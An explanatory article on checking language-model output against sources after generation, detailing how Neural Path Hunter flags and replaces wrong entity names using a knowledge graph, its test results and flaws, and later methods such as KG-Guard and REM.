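# Checking generated text against sources after it is written: Neural Path Hunter and later methods

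## Why generated text is checked after it is written

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns this from a very large body of writing, and its output is usually fluent whether or not the facts in it are right. One way to deal with the errors is to check the text after the model has written it. A separate procedure compares the text with some body of information and removes or corrects the statements that fail the comparison.

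In work on checking, a hallucination is a statement in generated text that the chosen source contradicts or does not support, though the word is also used more loosely. The source can be anything the text is checked against, such as a single document, a company's manuals, the web, an image, or a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl). A text is faithful when the source supports everything in it.

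### An answer with two errors

Suppose that someone asks a model about a small museum, and that the source is this (invented) notice:

> The Harwick Museum opened in 1931. Ellen Marsh designed the building, and her brother Thomas Marsh paid for it.

The model's answer is:

> The Harwick Museum opened in 1931. Thomas Marsh designed the building. About 40,000 people visit it each year.

The first sentence agrees with the notice. The second misstates the relation between a person and a building that both appear in the notice. This is an intrinsic hallucination, meaning that it contradicts the source. The visitor figure is an extrinsic hallucination because it adds something the notice does not contain.

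*Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) adapted the terms "extrinsic hallucination" and "intrinsic hallucination" from a 2020 paper by Maynez and colleagues and defined them for knowledge graphs. An extrinsic hallucination adds a span of text that matches no valid triple in the part of the graph around the topic of conversation. An intrinsic hallucination misuses a subject or an object, so that no direct path in the graph joins the two things the sentence connects. A reply counts as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported addition, however faithful the rest is.

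Dziri and colleagues remark that extrinsic errors are often the easier type to notice. This is true of their own example, in which a chatbot names Jay Roach as the director of *Titanic*, but less so of a figure of 40,000 visitors, which is plausible for a museum. The difference between the two types matters more when fixing them. The notice contains the right name for the second sentence but nothing to replace the visitor figure, so whoever runs the check must either delete the sentence with that figure or look in a wider source.

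Being faithful is also different from being true. If the notice was misprinted and the museum really opened in 1932, the first sentence of the answer is faithful but false. The visitor figure may be accurate even though it has no support. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a user who asks who holds a post now, when the only available passage is out of date and names a predecessor. A model that repeats the predecessor's name is faithful but wrong, while one that gives the current name may be right but has no support in the passage. If the user only wants to know whom the document names, the predecessor is the right answer. Checking text against a source therefore shows only whether the two agree, and someone still has to choose a reliable source.

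### The five steps

Methods differ a good deal in their details, but the task breaks down into five steps. On the museum answer they run as follows.

1. Split the answer into claims. A claim is one statement that can stand, and fail, by itself. The museum answer yields three. The "it" in the last sentence has to become "the Harwick Museum", since a claim that depends on its neighbours for its meaning is hard to look up.
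2. Find evidence for each claim. Evidence is the part of the source that bears on the claim. For the opening date it is the first sentence of the notice, and for the designer it is the second. A search for visitor numbers finds nothing.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The model or rule that makes this decision is the verifier. A good one passes the date and flags the other two claims.
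4. Repair what the verifier flagged. Here the repair puts "Ellen" in place of "Thomas" and deletes the sentence about visitors.
5. Check the repaired text again. A repair can go wrong. A model that rewrites the second sentence might produce "Ellen Marsh designed and paid for the building", which replaces one error with another. An error that the repair itself introduces is a correction harm, and only a second look will catch it.

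The third step matters most, and precision and recall measure how well a verifier performs it. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags. A verifier that flags only the claim about the designer has a precision of 1 out of 1, because its single flag is correct, and a recall of 1 out of 2, because it misses the other unsupported claim. A verifier that flags all three claims has a recall of 2 out of 2 and a precision of 2 out of 3. Its flag on the opening date is a false alarm, meaning a flag on a claim that the source supports.

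A verifier's precision and recall mean little on their own. A verifier that flags every sentence has perfect recall but is useless, because the repair step would then delete or rewrite the whole text. Whether false alarms or missed errors are worse depends on the use. A hospital that checks discharge summaries might accept many false alarms in order to miss few errors, while the operator of a casual chatbot might not.

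### How checking differs from training and from retrieval

Two other ways to reduce hallucinations act before the text is written. One, retrieval-augmented generation, runs a search and puts the documents it finds into the model's prompt, so that the model can draw on them as well as on its training. The other is to train the model to be more accurate, but this requires access to its internal parameters, or weights, which customers of a commercial model usually do not have.

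Huang notes that a draft can be revised without access to the model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to words. The same checker can therefore work on output from any model, and the user can keep it when switching models. An early example is Neural Path Hunter, which corrects wrong names in chatbot replies. Dziri and colleagues designed it to work on any generated response for which a knowledge graph is available, without retraining the model that wrote the response.

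A second advantage is that the checker can record the evidence it found for each claim, its verdict and any change it made. An editor who doubts the name "Ellen Marsh" can go straight to the line in the notice. Training produces no such record for a particular answer. Retrieval produces a list of the documents in the prompt, but the list does not show which passage each sentence is based on.

A retrieval system can be built to keep a finer record of which passages support each sentence. In one design that Huang describes, the model first selects short supporting passages and then writes each sentence from them, which makes some of the later checking easier. But if the model misses a passage at the start, the answer may leave out a valid fact. A model that writes first has more freedom to combine the information it has.

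Checking text after it is written takes extra time and computation. Even the museum answer requires one operation to split it into claims, three searches, three judgements and a repair, then a new judgement on each of the two remaining claims. A report of several pages may contain hundreds of claims.

Huang gives reasons for caution about having a model reread its own answer instead of searching for evidence. The second attempt draws on the same memory as the first, and in tests on reasoning tasks, self-correction without outside feedback could leave errors in place or add new ones. Sampling several answers and keeping what they agree on has a similar flaw, since a model can repeat a common misconception every time. Such agreement may help to decide which claims to check first, but it is a poor substitute for outside evidence.

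### Why retrieval does not remove the need

Putting retrieved documents in the prompt makes answers much more accurate, but a check is still useful because errors can remain. On FreshQA, a test of 500 questions that includes changing facts and false premises, adding search results to the prompt of OpenAI's older model GPT-4 raised accuracy by 47.0 percentage points under strict grading, according to figures that Huang collects. Strict grading examines every assertion in the answer. Under relaxed grading, which can credit a correct main answer despite a mistaken extra detail, the gain was 31.4 points. The two grades can differ when an answer is only partly right. Even after a successful search, for example, an answer may name the right office-holder but invent the date of appointment.

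Huang separates three decisions that retrieval depends on, and a failure at any of them can lead to the same wrong answer. The first is what to search for. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), in which the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis announced a knowledge test, gives an example. A question about "MCP" may clearly refer to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, but a model that doesn't know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find only irrelevant documents.

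The next step is to decide which source to trust. A page about an institution's former head can match the question perfectly but be out of date. If that page ranks first, a model that relies more on its search results will do worse. Several pages that agree may also all be copies of one article.

The last decision is which passages in the prompt the model uses. Moving a relevant passage within a long prompt changes performance. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write replies with the relevant facts supplied in its input, then asked human judges to assess 1,500 of the replies. Between about 21% and 40% contained a hallucination, depending on the method used to choose each word. GPT-2 is an older model and small by present standards, so these rates don't describe current models. The underlying problem is more lasting, because putting a fact in the prompt does not ensure that the model's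 output will match it.

Checking an answer after it is written also requires finding evidence, and can fail in some of the same ways as searching beforehand. But the system no longer has only the question to search with. It can take an exact statement from the answer, such as "Thomas Marsh designed the building", and look for the line in a source that supports or contradicts it.

### How often leading models guess in late 2026

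Better training might in time make all this unnecessary. Current measurements suggest that it has not done so yet. The most useful ones come from AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced as a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It measures what a model can recall, and also whether the model declines to answer when it cannot. In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1, for which, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explains, it removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Rates from before that change are not directly comparable with these:

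| Model and effort setting | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum) | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum) | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 2026 | 4% |

The November figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

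It is easy to misread these numbers. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. A model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible result.

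Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much the rate can differ from the total number of errors. At maximum effort it answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share on the test, and its net score is 67. The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so the gap implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Those 12 are a small share of all the questions but more than half of the 21 that the model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, with 58% correct and a net score of 54, gives only about 4 wrong answers per 100 because it declines more often.

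Greater knowledge does not by itself stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test, yet it has the highest rate in the table. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, accuracy rose by 10 points and the rate rose from 4% to 11%. Models have still improved since Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, when it reported that all but three of the models it had tried were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. But a reader still cannot tell whether a confident sentence from one of these models is wrong just by reading it.

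The test measures recall on questions with known answers, so "hallucination" there means a wrong answer. This limits its use as evidence for checking text against a source, because it doesn't measure how often a model makes errors when writing from documents. Artificial Analysis runs a separate test for that kind of work with the legal AI company Harvey, using 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Graders compare each finished piece of work with the documents supplied for the task, and a piece that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria.

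## How Neural Path Hunter finds and replaces wrong names

In an example from the Neural Path Hunter paper by Dziri and colleagues, one speaker asks about the book *The Witches*. The other answers that Roald Dahl wrote it, and that he also wrote *The Champion of the World*. A chatbot built on GPT-2 then replies, "Yes he did. He also wrote The Time Machine and The Invisible Man." H. G. Wells wrote both of those novels. The reply is grammatical and suits the conversation, so only the titles need to change. Neural Path Hunter keeps the sentence, blanks out the two titles and fills the gaps with names from a knowledge graph.

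### The conversations and the graph

The conversation comes from *OpenDialKG*, a dataset that Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019) built at Facebook by pairing crowd workers in chat sessions. One worker received an entity, such as a film or an athlete, and started a conversation about it. The other received a list of facts connected to that entity, chose the most natural ones and used them to write a reply in their own words. New facts appeared as the conversation moved to new entities. The dataset contains 15,673 dialogues with 91,209 turns, on films, books, sports and music. The facts came from Freebase, a public knowledge graph, which Moon and colleagues cut down to 1,190,658 triples about 100,813 entities. Dziri and colleagues kept only the examples that had a path in the graph attached, which left 23,314 for training and 2,954 each for validation and testing.

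Most of those million triples are irrelevant to any given reply, so the method searches only a k-hop subgraph, the part of the graph within k links of the entity under discussion. One hop from Roald Dahl leads to *The BFG* and *James and the Giant Peach*, and a second leads from the books to their genres. k has to stay small because neighbourhoods grow quickly. Ahrabian, Feizi and colleagues (2020) found in *Structure Aware Negative Sampling in Knowledge Graphs* that two hops reached about 34% of the entities in a benchmark graph drawn from Freebase, and three hops reached 83%. Dziri and colleagues' released code also limits the number of adjacent nodes, to 100 by default.

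At each turn, the chatbot receives the conversation so far and a few triples, and its reply should draw on at least one of the triples. Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations are both defined in terms of the subgraph. *The Time Machine* is an extrinsic error because no triple in Dahl's neighbourhood contains it.

The definition of an intrinsic error seems not to fit the paper's own example. It requires that no direct path join the two entities in the sentence. The example is the claim that Jay Roach produced *Meet the Parents*, which Dziri and colleagues treat as a misstatement of the real relationship between the two. If they have a real relationship, the graph would normally link them directly. Later in the paper, Dziri and colleagues use a broader description that covers this case, in which the reply names entities from the graph but asserts a relation that the graph does not support.

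### How often the chatbot added names

The method's design follows from a study of GPT-2's errors. Dziri and colleagues gave human judges 1,500 replies, 300 from each of five decoding methods, which are ways of choosing words using the model's next-word probabilities. Greedy search always takes the most likely word. Beam search keeps several partial sentences and returns the one with the highest overall probability. The other three methods draw words at random. Top-20 sampling draws from the 20 most likely words. Nucleus sampling, used with two settings, draws from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to 0.5 or 0.9.

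Three annotators judged each reply against the conversation, the triples and the one-hop paths, and the majority decided. They had to get at least 80% of a set of test questions right before they could start. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They sorted the replies without hallucination into faithful ones and generic ones, which state no facts, like "I don't know about that". The figures are percentages of replies:

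| Decoding method | Extrinsic only | Intrinsic only | Both | All hallucinated | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 17.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 21.3 | 69.0 | 9.7 |
| Beam search | 18.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 25.7 | 68.0 | 6.3 |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 25.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 31.7 | 64.7 | 3.7 |
| Nucleus, 0.5 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 33.0 | 59.9 | 7.0 |
| Top-20 sampling | 28.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 40.3 | 55.0 | 4.7 |

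Under every method, at least 70% of the hallucinated replies had only an extrinsic error, typically an unsupported name that the chatbot had introduced. Annotators found more than 95% of the replies from each method grammatical, so the errors did not show in the quality of the prose.

Dziri and colleagues also conclude that replies contain more hallucinations as they become more varied and less generic, but the figures support this only loosely. Moving from greedy search to top-20 sampling halves the share of generic replies and nearly doubles the share of hallucinations. But nucleus sampling at 0.9 produces the fewest generic replies of any setting, and slightly fewer hallucinations than at 0.5.

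The training data is one likely cause of wrong names. In 54.8% of the human replies in OpenDialKG, the worker named an entity that neither the conversation nor the one-hop subgraph supports. Some of these names may be legitimate, because Moon and colleagues also showed workers facts two hops away. Still, workers were free to add what they knew, and many evidently did. A person who mentions an extra film has usually heard of it, but a model trained on such replies learns to add names without learning the facts behind them.

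### Marking the doubtful names

Because the errors are mostly in names, Neural Path Hunter checks names and leaves the rest of the reply alone. Its verifier, called the critic, is a version of RoBERTa, a language model made for analysing text rather than writing it. The critic takes in the conversation, the triples for the turn and the reply, and labels each word of the reply 0 or 1. On the Dahl reply, a correct output marks only the words of the two titles. This labelling also splits the reply into claims, since each name is in effect one claim.

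To learn this task the critic needed replies with the errors already marked, and none existed. Dziri and colleagues made their own by damaging the human replies in OpenDialKG in two ways:

- **Replacement.** They exchanged each name for another of the same type, a person for a person or a place for a place, that appears neither in the subgraph nor in the conversation. This imitates an extrinsic error.
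- **Reversal.** They swapped the subject and the object, so that "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" became "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". This imitates an intrinsic error.

About 60% of the corrupted replies were made by replacement and 40% by reversal, and none by both. The replacements are useful because they have the same type as the originals. If a city replaced an author, the critic could spot the error from the grammar and would learn little about comparing a reply with triples.

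Reversing subject and object is a cruder method. It can produce a person "written by" a book, which the critic can learn to reject without looking at any source. Realistic intrinsic errors sound plausible. In the museum example, the sentence that credits Thomas Marsh with his sister's building is one such error, and reversal would never produce it. Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) later addressed this problem in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*. They used human feedback to identify how graph-based chatbots get facts wrong, imitated these errors with a series of artificial changes, and released the results as a dataset named FADE.

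The training data has a second problem. The critic learns to accept as correct the replies that Dziri and colleagues left undamaged, but by the paper's count more than half of the human replies contain an unsupported name. The critic therefore learns to pass some names that it should flag.

### Finding a name for each gap

After the critic flags the names, the second component, the entity mention retriever, hides them and looks for replacements. For each gap, it computes a query, which is a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes what kind of name would fit. It then compares the query with the vectors that represent the entities in the subgraph.

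The query begins with a masked language model, a smaller RoBERTa. Such a model learns by guessing hidden words from the text on both sides of them. Given the conversation, the triples and the reply with its gaps, it produces a vector for each hidden position. A title usually covers several positions, so the retriever takes the vectors at its beginning and end and keeps the larger number in each place:

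hᵢ = MaxPool(h_begin, h_end)

If the two vectors were (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, −0.1), the result would be (0.5, 0.9). This vector describes the gap from its surroundings, but it takes no account of what the retriever has put in the earlier gaps. A second model, GPT-2, adds that information as it works through the gaps from left to right:

qᵢ = LM(W[eᵢ₋₁, hᵢ])

Here eᵢ₋₁ is the vector of the name retrieved for the previous gap. The square brackets join it end to end with hᵢ to make a vector twice the usual length, and the learned matrix W brings that vector back to the usual length. LM is GPT-2, and its output qᵢ is the query. In the Dahl reply, the query for the second title depends on the title chosen for the first, which can help avoid naming the same book twice.

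The entities need their own vectors, which the paper calls the entity memory. Dziri and colleagues tried two versions. In the simpler one, they ran GPT-2 on the short descriptions that OpenDialKG attaches to many triples and pooled the output into one vector per entity. The other version passes the same GPT-2 vectors through CompGCN, a neural network for graphs with many types of relation. Over a few rounds, CompGCN mixes each entity's vector with those of its neighbours across the whole graph. Training can keep adjusting the vectors in both versions. The simpler version worked much better in the paper's tests.

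### Scoring the candidates

To compare a query with an entity, the retriever uses a formula named DistMult. It comes from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, though Dziri and colleagues cite a different 2014 paper for it. In its usual form, DistMult estimates whether a triple is valid by multiplying the vectors of subject, relation and object place by place and adding up the products. Neural Path Hunter puts the query where the relation would go:

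score(c, q, x) = c₁q₁x₁ + c₂q₂x₂ + … + c_d q_d x_d

The context entity is c, the candidate is x, and d is the length of the vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dahl's vector is (1, 2) and the query is (1, 0.5). If *The BFG* has the vector (2, 1), its score is 1 × 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 3. If *Tales of the Unexpected* has the vector (1, 0.5), its score is 1.5. The retriever fills the gap with the highest-scoring candidate, which is *The BFG*.

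DistMult gives a triple the same score when its subject and object are swapped, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. *A Non-commutative Bilinear Model for Answering Path Queries in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) calls this a severe limitation, because most real relations run in only one direction. It matters less in Neural Path Hunter, because the retriever computes a new query for every gap, while an ordinary knowledge-graph model must use one fixed vector for "written by" in both directions. The retriever can therefore produce one query for a gap that needs an author and a different one for a gap that needs a book.

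More seriously, because the query takes the relation's place, the retriever never selects a relation by name. Every candidate within one hop of Dahl is linked to him, but the formula does not require the link to match the verb in the sentence. For example, the graph links *Tales of the Unexpected* to Dahl by the relation "TV regular appearance". If the retriever had put that title after "He also wrote", the triple would not have supported the sentence.

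### Training the retriever

The retriever is trained on the human replies with every name hidden, and it learns to rank each original name above the alternatives. When a reply has several gaps, the retriever is given the correct name for the previous gap during training. In use, it relies on its own earlier choices, so a mistake in the first gap can affect the second.

The training minimises a sum of two losses, which are measures of error:

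L = L_MLE + 0.5 × L_NCE

L_MLE is the standard loss for language models and falls as the model gives higher probability to the words of the human reply. L_NCE is a contrastive loss that falls as the score of the right name rises relative to the scores of wrong names, known as negatives. Dziri and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 1 for L_NCE and chose 0.5 because it did best on the validation data. Training took about four hours on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, and training the critic took two more.

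What a model learns depends partly on where its negatives come from. Ahrabian and colleagues compared two ways of choosing them for the word "arachnoid" in a graph of English vocabulary. Drawing at random from the whole graph gave words such as "diner", "refusal" and "landscape", which a model can reject without learning much. When they drew only from words within two hops of "arachnoid", they got "arthropod", "wolf spider" and "garden spider". These are called hard negatives, and a model has to learn finer distinctions to reject them.

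The Neural Path Hunter paper describes its negative examples inconsistently. The training section describes them as triples outside the subgraph, drawn uniformly from all entities. The experiments section instead describes using either 50 hard negatives, drawn from inside the subgraph by the method of Ahrabian and colleagues, or the correct answers to the other examples in the same training batch. The reported results use these two sources, and the hard negatives did better.

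Hard negatives can include names that the source supports. If a worker's reply named *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, *The BFG* can be among the negatives even though Dahl wrote it too. The contrastive loss therefore trains the retriever to guess which supported name a person would have mentioned. Replacements stay tied to the source because every candidate must come from the subgraph.

### A wrong sign in the printed loss

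The contrastive loss appears in the paper with what is almost certainly a misprint. Writing s(t) for the score of the right triple and Σs(t′) for the sum of the scores of the wrong ones, the printed formula is:

L_NCE = −log s(t) − log(s(t) + Σs(t′))

The usual form of this loss, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, is the negative logarithm of the right answer's share of the total:

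L = −log[s(t) / (s(t) + Σs(t′))] = −log s(t) + log(s(t) + Σs(t′))

The second term should therefore have a plus sign. The scores also have to be positive, because a negative number has no real logarithm, but DistMult can give negative scores. Van den Oord and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the exponential of the raw score.

The invented scores from above show why the sign matters. Suppose *The BFG* is the right answer, with a raw score of 3, and *Tales of the Unexpected* is the only negative, with a raw score of 1.5. Their exponentials are about 20.1 and 4.5, and the standard loss is 0.20. If the wrong title's score rises to 2.9, the standard loss rises to 0.64, as it should, but the value of the printed formula falls from −6.20 to −6.64. Because training minimizes the loss, training on the printed formula would push the scores of wrong answers up.

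Dziri's doctoral thesis, *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (2023), repeats the formula with the same minus sign. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula. Training on that formula would not have taught the retriever to rank right names above wrong ones, but in the tests it usually ranked the right name first.

### The repaired reply

For the Roald Dahl conversation, the triples supplied with the turn state that Dahl wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and that its genre is fantasy. Neither *The Time Machine* nor *The Invisible Man* appears in them, and the critic flags both. The retriever then searches Dahl's neighbourhood, and the paper lists the five paths it ranked highest:

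1. *The BFG*, written by, Roald Dahl
2. *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, written by, Roald Dahl
3. *You Only Live Twice*, written by, Roald Dahl
4. *James and the Giant Peach*, written by, Roald Dahl
5. *Tales of the Unexpected*, TV regular appearance, Roald Dahl

The top two names fill the gaps, and the repaired sentence is "He also wrote The BFG and Charlie and the Chocolate Factory." The words around the titles have not changed. The triple that supports *The BFG* was not among those given to the chatbot. Neural Path Hunter found it by searching the wider subgraph.

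Choosing the third path would have produced a reply that was faithful to the graph but misleading in a conversation about books. Dahl wrote the screenplay of the film *You Only Live Twice*, but Ian Fleming wrote the novel.

Several names can often repair the same reply. In another of the paper's examples, someone asks for a film directed by Jean-Pierre Jeunet and the chatbot offers *The Bourne Ultimatum*. The supplied triples are about *Micmacs*, but the retriever puts in *Alien: Resurrection*, which answers the question just as well because the graph also lists Jeunet as its director. Scoring the repair only against the human reply would give it no credit for this.

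Neural Path Hunter makes a single pass and does not check its repairs before it returns the reply. Later knowledge-graph methods have changed both how repairs are made and the number of passes. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes one of them, KGR, in which a large language model does every step. The model extracts the factual statements from its own draft, selects and checks facts from the graph, and revises the draft to match. It can therefore in principle correct a whole statement, whereas Neural Path Hunter could only replace a name.

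*KG-Guard* (2026) checks answers that are sets of entities in a graph. It flags individual entities as unsupported, and the flags guide a revision, which it can check again. Across three datasets, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 17.4 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first revision.

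## What the tests of Neural Path Hunter showed

Dziri and colleagues report that Neural Path Hunter improved the faithfulness of chatbot replies by 20.35%. A repair succeeds only if the critic flags the incorrect name and the retriever then finds a correct replacement, so this figure depends on both components.

### The critic and the retriever

The critic had a precision of 83% and a recall of 61%. In a batch of replies with 100 wrong names, it would flag 61 and miss 39. It would also flag about 12 correct names, and the retriever might replace some of those with wrong ones, a correction harm.

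Das and colleagues later tested a detector trained on the same two kinds of artificial damage, using 500 replies that people had checked. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for identifying which words were wrong was 68.2, close to the 70 calculated from the original precision and recall. A smaller model trained on their own FADE data scored 85.7. The comparison favours FADE because 300 of the 500 replies came from FADE's artificially damaged text, while the other 200 were real chatbot output.

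The retriever ranked the correct entity first in 73% of cases. "Correct" means the name the human worker had used, so the figure probably understates how often the top choice was acceptable. For example, *Alien: Resurrection* would count as a miss. But a reply with several gaps is more likely to contain an error. If errors are independent, the retriever restores both names in a two-gap reply only about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73).

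This helps to explain the most striking of the ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes). When Dziri and colleagues masked every name in a reply, not only those the critic had flagged, the scores fell sharply. Most of the chatbot's replies were already faithful, and masking all their names made the retriever choose each one again, with roughly a one in four chance of choosing something else. Much of the critic's value therefore came from leaving correct names alone, which it did fairly well despite its modest recall.

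Scores fell less in the other ablations, in which Dziri and colleagues removed the contrastive loss or the masked language model, or took the entity vectors from CompGCN.

### Where the 20.35% comes from

The main result uses FeQA, an automatic measure of faithfulness that Durmus and colleagues published in 2020. FeQA turns the statements in a text into questions, has a question-answering model answer them from the source, and compares those answers with the text. If a reply names *The Time Machine* as a book by Dahl, the question might be which book Dahl wrote, and the model would find a different answer in the source. Scores go up to 100, and higher scores mean closer agreement.

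Dziri and colleagues applied the repair to three chatbots. GPT2-KG, the chatbot from their study of errors, receives triples with each turn. AdapterBot adds small trainable modules to a language model whose other weights stay fixed. GPT2-KE receives no triples because its developers trained the facts into its weights.

| Chatbot | FeQA before | FeQA after | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
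| GPT2-KG | 26.54 | 28.98 | 2.44 | 9.2% |
| AdapterBot | 23.11 | 27.21 | 4.10 | 17.7% |
| GPT2-KE | 19.54 | 26.21 | 6.67 | 34.1% |

The 20.35% is the mean of the three relative gains. The average absolute gain is 4.4 points on a 100-point scale. GPT2-KE raises the percentage because it had the lowest starting score and the largest gain, 6.67 points. The paper's text attributes that gain to AdapterBot, but the results table shows it was GPT2-KE's.

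After repair, GPT2-KE scored 26.21, close to the 26.54 that GPT2-KG scored without repair. The two chatbots differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that giving a chatbot the triples beforehand may help about as much as correcting the names afterwards. Doing both gave the best score, though the extra benefit was small.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022) found an even smaller gain in *RHO (ρ)*, where they reran Neural Path Hunter as a baseline for their own chatbot. On the same dataset, Neural Path Hunter raised GPT-2's FeQA score from 39.60 to 40.83, a relative gain of 3.1%. With BART, a different language model, the score rose from 39.00 to 42.41, or 8.7%. The repair helped in both experiments, but GPT-2's score before repair was 13 points higher in the rerun than in the original paper, so FeQA scores from different experiments, and percentages based on them, are hard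 to compare.

Dziri and colleagues also used the critic as a measure, counting the share of replies it flagged as containing a hallucination. That share fell for all three chatbots, by about 8 percentage points for AdapterBot. This is weak evidence because, unlike FeQA, the critic was also used to choose which names to replace. Any kind of error the critic cannot detect goes uncounted both before and after the repair.

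### What the human judges saw

The human evaluation showed a much larger effect. Judges marked 97.5% of the GPT2-KG replies as hallucinated before repair and 56.5% after. The share they considered fluent fell from 92.5% to 88.5%, a small drop for a method that puts new names into a finished sentence.

The starting rate of 97.5% is much higher than the 21% to 40% of replies in which the earlier study of this chatbot found hallucinations, because the judges saw only replies that the critic had flagged. The result therefore shows how well the repair works once the critic has found a problem, and excludes every reply in which the critic missed one.

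Of 100 replies written with greedy search, about 21 contain a hallucination, and a rough calculation suggests that Neural Path Hunter would reduce this to about 16. The critic would catch about 13 of the 21 if its 61% recall on names also held for whole replies. The judges' figures imply that repair fixes about 42% of flagged replies, which is 5 or 6 of the 13. This calculation leaves out any replies that the repair spoils.

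The judges of the repaired replies also saw the path that the retriever had found in the graph, while the judges of the original replies had no such path. Showing the path makes sense, because without it a judge might call a sound repair such as *The BFG* unsupported. But seeing the supporting fact may also make a judge more willing to accept a reply, so some of the improvement may come from this difference.

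Ji and colleagues also asked judges about repaired replies, and did not report limiting the sample to flagged ones. The judges found 72.67% of the repaired GPT-2 replies faithful, so more than a quarter still contained a hallucination. Extrinsic errors remained about twice as common as intrinsic ones. They gave no human ratings for the unrepaired GPT-2 replies, so readers cannot tell from this evaluation how much the repair improved them.

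### Where the repairs failed

Dziri and colleagues describe several failures with different causes. In an example about the novelist Jay Asher, the subgraph did not contain the right entity, so more training would not have produced a correct repair.

An example involving Tony Kaye shows how the critic's low recall can leave an error uncorrected. The critic did not flag the error, so the retriever could not replace it.

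In another case the repair produced "married to United Kingdom". A person's neighbourhood in a graph often includes a country, through a link such as nationality, and the retriever does not match links to verbs. Unlike an ordinary wrong name, such an error makes the reply absurd, but a reader will at least notice it.

The dialogue involving the novelist Kylie Scott is harder to deal with, because the repaired reply agrees with the graph but the conversation as a whole is still false. Das and colleagues call such errors "history corrupted" hallucinations, in which a wrong name earlier in the conversation influences the new reply. For example, if an earlier turn credits a book to the wrong author, the search may start from that author. The retriever can then insert a real title by that person, and the result will match a triple but continue the original mistake. To prevent this, a checker would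 have to check the earlier turns too.

Das and colleagues asked people to sort the errors in 800 replies from a GPT-2 chatbot, 200 for each of four decoding methods. History-corrupted errors appeared in about 4% of replies under every method. With greedy search, they made up almost a fifth of all hallucinations.

The most common type of error in that study, and the hardest to detect, was a wrong name that closely resembles the right one, such as one film director in place of another. Dziri and colleagues had trained the critic on substitute names of the same type as the originals, but they had not sought out especially similar ones.

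Ji and colleagues give an example in which the repaired reply still contains titles that the source doesn't support. A user asks what else Judy Davis has appeared in, and the supplied triple contains the film *The Ref*. After repair, the chatbot answers with "The Referendum" and *The Golden Compass*. The human reply in the dataset lists *The Ref* and *My Brilliant Career*. *My Brilliant Career* is correct, but the source doesn't support it either, so a strict checker would also flag the human reply.

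### Rewriting the whole reply

Neural Path Hunter needs a knowledge graph and can change only names. Jang, Son and colleagues (2023) removed both restrictions in *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations*. Their method, REM, uses an ordinary passage of text as its source and rewrites the whole reply.

REM first scores the reply with DAE, a model that estimates whether the source supports the grammatical links between the words in a sentence. If the score falls below a threshold, usually 0.5, a version of BART writes a new reply from the source and the faulty reply. Jang and colleagues trained this model on two tasks at once, marking the names in the source and writing a faithful reply. They hoped the first task would help with the second.

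REM raised the average DAE score of replies from a standard BART chatbot from 0.60 to 0.83 on FoCus, a dataset of conversations about landmarks, but only from 0.84 to 0.87 on Wizard of Wikipedia. On CMUDoG, which contains conversations about films, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.40, but the replies' word overlap with the human ones fell slightly by one common measure.

Marking names helped little in this version of the method. The smaller REM model's DAE score on FoCus was 0.83 with that task and 0.82 without it. Marking names helped more as an instruction to a large language model. When Jang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to revise its own replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.47. When they told it to pick out the key names in the source first, the score reached 0.63.

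A model that rewrites the whole reply can also drop what the reply was about. In one example, the chatbot gives the wrong name for a film's director. REM's rewrite lists the director's awards, which the source supports, but no longer says who directed the film.

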